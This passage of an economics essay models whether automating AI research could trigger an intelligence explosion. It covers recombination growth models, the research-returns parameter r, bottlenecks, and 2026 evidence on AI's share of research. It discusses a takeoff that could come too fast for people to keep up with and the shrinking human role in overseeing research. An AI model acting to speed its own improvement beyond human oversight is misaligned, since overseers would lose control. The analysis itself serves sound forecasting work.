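Steady growth since 1950 is strong evidence against the view that growth is still accelerating. If people can combine up to four goods, the calibrated model implies a blow-up in 25 years when output per person grows 2 percent a year. It would also have implied a blow-up within 25 years in the 1950s.

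AI could raise *P*, the chance that a plausible combination works. A tenfold rise in *P* would cut the remaining 25 years to two and a half and immediately make growth ten times as fast. Allowing larger combinations would have a bigger effect. With 300 goods, extending the calibration's formula from groups of four to groups of five would multiply the rate of invention by about 38.

These figures come from an equation that has failed since 1950, so they show only how sensitive it is. The version in which people can test only a limited number of combinations a year is more believable, and AI's role in it is clearer. In that version, steady growth means that untested combinations have piled up. If inventors test one plausible combination in a thousand, an AI that could test them all would make invention about a thousand times as fast, and the original explosion would resume. Nobody has measured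 the backlog, and it may consist mostly of things not worth making.

### AI as a searcher of combinations

Callaghan's *The Post Science Paradigm of Scientific Discovery* (2025) connects AI with Weitzman's theory of recombination. He argues that AI is making new ideas almost free, and that guided search will replace trial and error in fields where computers can use enough of the existing knowledge. His main example is proteomics, the study of proteins, which can fold and interact in effectively infinite ways. The paper is speculative, and its argument depends on equations that assume uncertainty falls to nearly zero once knowledge passes a threshold. Callaghan gives no evidence that any field has such a threshold.

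Weitzman's limit is the cost of developing ideas, so it would remain even if the ideas themselves were free. In the earlier example, one test in a hundred succeeded and the stock of ideas grew by 2.1 percent a year. Suppose that 60 percent of the cost is thinking and 40 percent is physical work, such as growing cells. If AI makes the thinking free, the same budget pays for two and a half times as many tests, and growth rises to about 5 percent. A good searcher, though, helps mostly by reducing the number of failed experiments. If AI instead leaves the cost per test unchanged but chooses candidates so well that one in ten succeeds, growth rises to 21 percent.

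Both gains happen only once. A chance of success cannot exceed 1, so better choices can multiply growth in this example by at most a hundred, after which growth is exponential again. For growth to keep accelerating, working ideas would have to become steadily easier to find as their number rose. In Jones's model of recipes, even a huge increase in search may achieve little. With his exponential distribution, evaluating a quadrillion recipes instead of a trillion improves the best one by only a quarter.

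### AI in place of the missing inventors

In the population models, higher output stopped leading to more inventors after the demographic transition. AI could restore that link, since higher output buys more chips to run AI systems that can do research. Computing power can also grow much faster than a population. A population growing by 3 percent a year takes 23 years to double. The world's stock of computing power for AI has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*.

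The loop could even run on a fixed stock of chips, if AI systems improved the software. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how economists derive this from Jones's equation for ideas. In the notation used earlier, the equation is

*dA/dt* = *g* × *L*^*ψ* × *A*^*φ*.

Let *A* now stand for the efficiency of AI software and *L* for the number of AI researchers. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many researchers, so *L* is proportional to *A*. Substituting this gives

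*dA/dt* = constant × *A*^(*ψ* + *φ*).

Growth accelerates if *ψ* + *φ* is above 1, or equivalently if *r* = *ψ*/(1 − *φ*) is above 1. This ratio appeared earlier as the long-run growth of technology for each percent of population growth. Here, a ratio above 1 means that doubling the research effort eventually more than doubles efficiency. The loop can still explode even if ideas get harder to find, provided that they do not get harder too quickly.

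The next table shows how much the outcome depends on *r*. It assumes that AI does all the research, that doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of research, and that efficiency would triple in a year at the starting pace.

| *r* | What happens to the pace of progress | Blow-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | halves after 3.6 years | never |
| 1 | stays the same | never |
| 1.05 | rises tenfold after 17 years | after 19 years |
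| 1.2 | rises tenfold after 4.9 years | after 5.5 years |
| 1.5 | rises tenfold after 2.5 years | after 2.7 years |
| 1.9 | rises tenfold after 1.7 years | after 1.9 years |

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's central estimates of *r* for three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) relies on these estimates. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They define an "intelligence explosion" as a period in which AI compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They calculate that if *r* stayed in this range and nothing else got in the way, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, so that a year's progress would take about five weeks.

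Chan and colleagues also estimate that, once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's chips could do the work of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. But Chan and colleagues concede that the estimates of *r* rest on little data and simple models. The data also come from a time when people did nearly all the research, and AI researchers may duplicate one another's work either more or less than people do.

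Ord points out that this model increases the number of AI workers but not their intelligence. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also use their research effort to make their successors smarter.

### From AI research to the whole economy

Faster progress in AI software would not automatically make the economy grow faster. Koppl and colleagues' production function, *Y* = *M* × *K*^(1/3) × *L*^(2/3), shows one way that it could. If machines could do everything people do, labour would become another kind of capital, and output would be simply

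*Y* = *M* × *K*.

With the paper's saving rate of 25 percent and wear of 6 percent, capital and output grow by 3 percent a year if each unit of capital yields 0.36 units of output. If technology (*M*) doubles, growth rises to 12 percent a year, and if it doubles again, to 30 percent. In an ordinary economy, one doubling of *M* speeds up growth only for a while, because the number of workers does not rise with the number of machines.

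This is the extreme case, since it requires machines that can nurse patients and repair roofs. In 2017, the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out more general conditions for accelerating growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats that work as a foundation of the economics of AI that improves AI.

A later model, in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, requires much less automation outside software. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combine two feedback loops, one in which progress in each research sector helps the others and one in which higher output pays for more research. Their simple simulation, calibrated to trends in AI, reaches a singularity within six years when AI does all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors.

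That is a surprisingly small amount of automation outside software. The effect of automation on output also depends heavily on how tasks fit together. Suppose AI does nine-tenths of all work a thousand times faster, and people do the rest at their old speed. In a Cobb-Douglas function, the form Koppl and colleagues use, plenty of one input makes up for a shortage of another, and output rises 500-fold. If every product must go through each task in turn, output rises less than tenfold, because the last tenth takes as long as before.

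World Commerce Review's column uses the Cobb-Douglas form but acknowledges that bottlenecks are important to the economics of AI, citing 2026 work by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti. With bottlenecks, each additional AI worker adds less as AI workers become abundant, and the growth they cause trails off. The column argues that automating new tasks quickly enough can offset this. In its example, halving the share of work left to people doubles the highest output AI can make possible. If the share halved every year, output could keep doubling every year, but the remaining tasks would presumably be the hardest to automate.

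### What could slow AI research

The same problem arises inside AI companies, where researchers test ideas by training trial models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. Without chips for their experiments, a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unknown whether they have to. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, but small experiments can also mislead.

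Some software improvements help only when companies also use more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the size of the training run. In that case, AI systems could discover excellent algorithms, but the gains would not appear until new data centres were built.

AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes, each using half the computing power. If AI cuts the computing power for one of them to almost nothing, total efficiency nearly doubles and then stops improving until somebody improves the other. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where it can check results easily, for example in making models run faster, and less in finding new model designs.

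Data could run short too. Chan and colleagues say that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress. AI systems can practise on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, but in biology they may have to wait for the results of an experiment.

Ord is interested in the limit set by the generation time, his term for how long each turn of the loop takes. If the generation time is fixed, the loop cannot reach infinity on a finite date, just as the TAP equation cannot when it advances in whole steps. A blow-up requires ever shorter turns. In an example Ord takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, computer speeds double in two years, then in one, then in half a year, and so on, reaching infinity after four years. If no doubling can take less than three months, the first four take 3.75 years and speeds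 then rise sixteenfold a year, which is extraordinarily fast but only exponential growth.

A minimum time per generation would rule out a mathematical singularity, but a takeoff could still be too sudden for people to keep up with. Training runs for leading models can take three months or more, which allows about four generations a year. If the first generation doubled a system's abilities and each later one multiplied them by the square of the previous factor (4, 16 and 256), the total gain after one year would be more than 32,000-fold.

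### What follows from the industrial revolution

One past takeoff is weak evidence for another, and how weak depends on what caused the first. If the cause was recombination alone, AI matters only by changing how quickly people find useful combinations. If the cause was the feedback loop between people and ideas, the case that AI could bring another takeoff is stronger, because AI could restart that loop.

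If Britain's takeoff had particular causes, we can't infer a general rule for the next one from history. Some of those causes have counterparts today. In Allen's account, inventors had a reason to build machines that saved more in wages than they cost, and AI companies have the same reason. Political conditions can also hinder a takeoff. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. In the combinatorial model, this would lower *P* and so delay the takeoff.

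The pace of the first takeoff is a poor guide to how suddenly AI could bring another. English growth accelerated over two or three centuries partly because people had to be born, learn a trade and hear about one another's inventions. A company can copy a trained AI system as soon as it has the chips to run it. But factories, clinical trials and power stations still take years, so the more an AI takeoff depends on them, the more useful the first takeoff becomes as a guide.

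### Where things stood in late 2026

Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists and AI researchers, made the most direct attempt to find out whether the loop is already strong enough. They ask whether AI progress would accelerate if the number of human researchers and computing power stayed fixed. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that combines results from many tests.

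On their figures, doubling the efficiency of AI software adds about 4.5 points to the index. If each point makes AI research about 15 percent more productive, 4.5 points roughly double the effective research effort. They take *r* to be 1, so doubling the effort eventually doubles efficiency again, which is just enough to sustain the loop. If each point adds less than 15 percent, each round of improvement is smaller than the last. Mokyr's account of science and technique has the same kind of threshold.

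Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9 percent a point. When Anthropic released its AI model Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them about four times as productive. The company's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent a point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would require a roughly tenfold gain over the same 16 points. At 9 percent, the loop still amplifies other improvements, but progress would not accelerate by itself. One percent more research effort from other sources would eventually raise efficiency by about 2.3 percent instead of 1.

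The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say, because it is the engineers' own estimate. In a survey by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, technical workers put their gain at 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain would mean only about 4 percent a point. But an average over 16 points hides any recent increase, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising.

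The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. With Ho and Whitfill's highest value for *r*, 1.9, it falls to 8 percent, so a gain of 9 percent would be enough to make the loop self-sustaining. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort is now growing much faster than the threefold a year in the calculation, *r* is lower than 1 and the threshold is above 15 percent. The loop is plausibly not yet self-sustaining, but the margin is small compared with the uncertainty. Chan and colleagues reach the same conclusion by citing this calculation, so they do not confirm it independently.

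METR (2026), which shares two authors with the paper, discusses the paper's implications. It lists several reasons why an acceleration might fizzle out, finds overwhelming evidence for none of them, and concludes that a rapid and extended acceleration cannot be ruled out.

The automation of the work itself is easier to see. Anthropic reports that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. It also reports that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic is reporting on its own product, and these figures measure how much of the work AI does more than how much progress results.

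People still did important parts of the research. In August 2026, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reported that humans still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. Chan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-6 still failed some debugging tasks that experienced researchers could complete in hours or days.

Forecasts of what comes next vary widely and are about different events. In August 2025, experts gave a median chance of 20 percent that growth in effective computing power (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) would triple its pace by 2029; the median among forecasters with strong records was 8 percent. In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Clark put the chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at over 60 percent. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a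 November 2026 forecast update from the AI Futures Project titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Even full automation might not lead to an explosion if *r* is below 1.

### Testing for acceleration

Chan and colleagues describe AI progress over the last few years as rapid but largely steady. A change in that pace should show up in the Epoch index, but the index combines software progress with growth in computing power. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, software efficiency triples each year and the computing power used for training rises four- to fivefold, which together should raise the index by about 17 points a year. If software progress became twice as fast, the index would rise by about 24 points a year, only 40 percent faster than before. If training runs also stopped growing, it would rise by only 14 points a year, so progress would appear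 to slow even though software was improving twice as fast.

The other common measure is METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks an AI system can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. According to Chan and colleagues, the AI research tasks that systems can complete lengthened from seconds in 2023 to hours or days in 2026. This is an enormous change, but growth is super-exponential only if the doubling time shrinks. Even if it does, success on test tasks may not carry over to research, where nobody knows the answer in advance.

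A better test would measure how much computing power it takes to reach a fixed level of ability. This would separate improvements in software from growth in training runs, and it is the quantity that feeds back in the loop. But estimates of the computing power used by models since 2024 are poor, because companies publish little about it. Outsiders also don't know how the companies divide their research budgets among people, experiments and running AI systems. Cunningham and colleagues ask for both kinds of data, and Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report such indicators.

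### Capability, research and output

AI capability is the most likely of the three to change suddenly. Its loop runs through software, which companies can put to use within days, and by the calculations above, its pace of improvement could change tenfold within a few years of full automation. A sudden change is still far from certain, because it needs both an *r* above 1 and enough computing power for experiments. It may also be uneven. Cunningham and colleagues expect acceleration first in narrow abilities such as programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, and later, if at all, in the abilities that matter across the economy.

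Research outside AI would probably speed up at different times in different fields. Mathematicians need little equipment, so AI could accelerate their work almost at once. Drug researchers would get better candidates early but still wait years for clinical trials. A count of papers or patents would be a poor measure of progress, since AI makes both easier to write. Useful results, such as approved drugs or better batteries, would be stronger evidence, but they arrive later.

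Total output should change last. If AI cuts the cost of a task that accounts for 1 percent of spending by nine-tenths, the direct saving is a one-time 0.9 percent of output. Larger effects have to come from new technology and from investment that spreads it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or less than half a percent a year.

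Executives may be underestimating AI, or its effect may come late, as steam's did. World Commerce Review's column allows for such a delay, since output may show little sign of an explosion for decades if the feedback is only slightly stronger than an explosion requires. Davidson and colleagues' six-year timeline would require much faster automation than firms now report.

The share of research that AI does moved first and is already rising quickly, but it can approach 100 percent without an explosion. Software efficiency should rise next, then broader capability and AI companies' revenue, and finally economic output. Revenue and budgets need careful interpretation, because investors fund much of the current spending on chips based on what they expect AI to earn. Such spending cannot outgrow the economy for long. If it started at 1 percent of output and doubled every year, it would reach 64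 percent after six years.

Economists relying on output statistics would be slow to detect any but the largest change in growth. If growth varies randomly by 2 percentage points a year, an economist who knew the old rate would need about four years of figures to be reasonably sure that it had risen from 2 to 4 percent. A jump to 20 percent would be clear within a year. According to the table above, if *r* is 1.5, AI research would be going ten times as fast after two and a half years, well before the economist could be sure of the rise to 4 percent.
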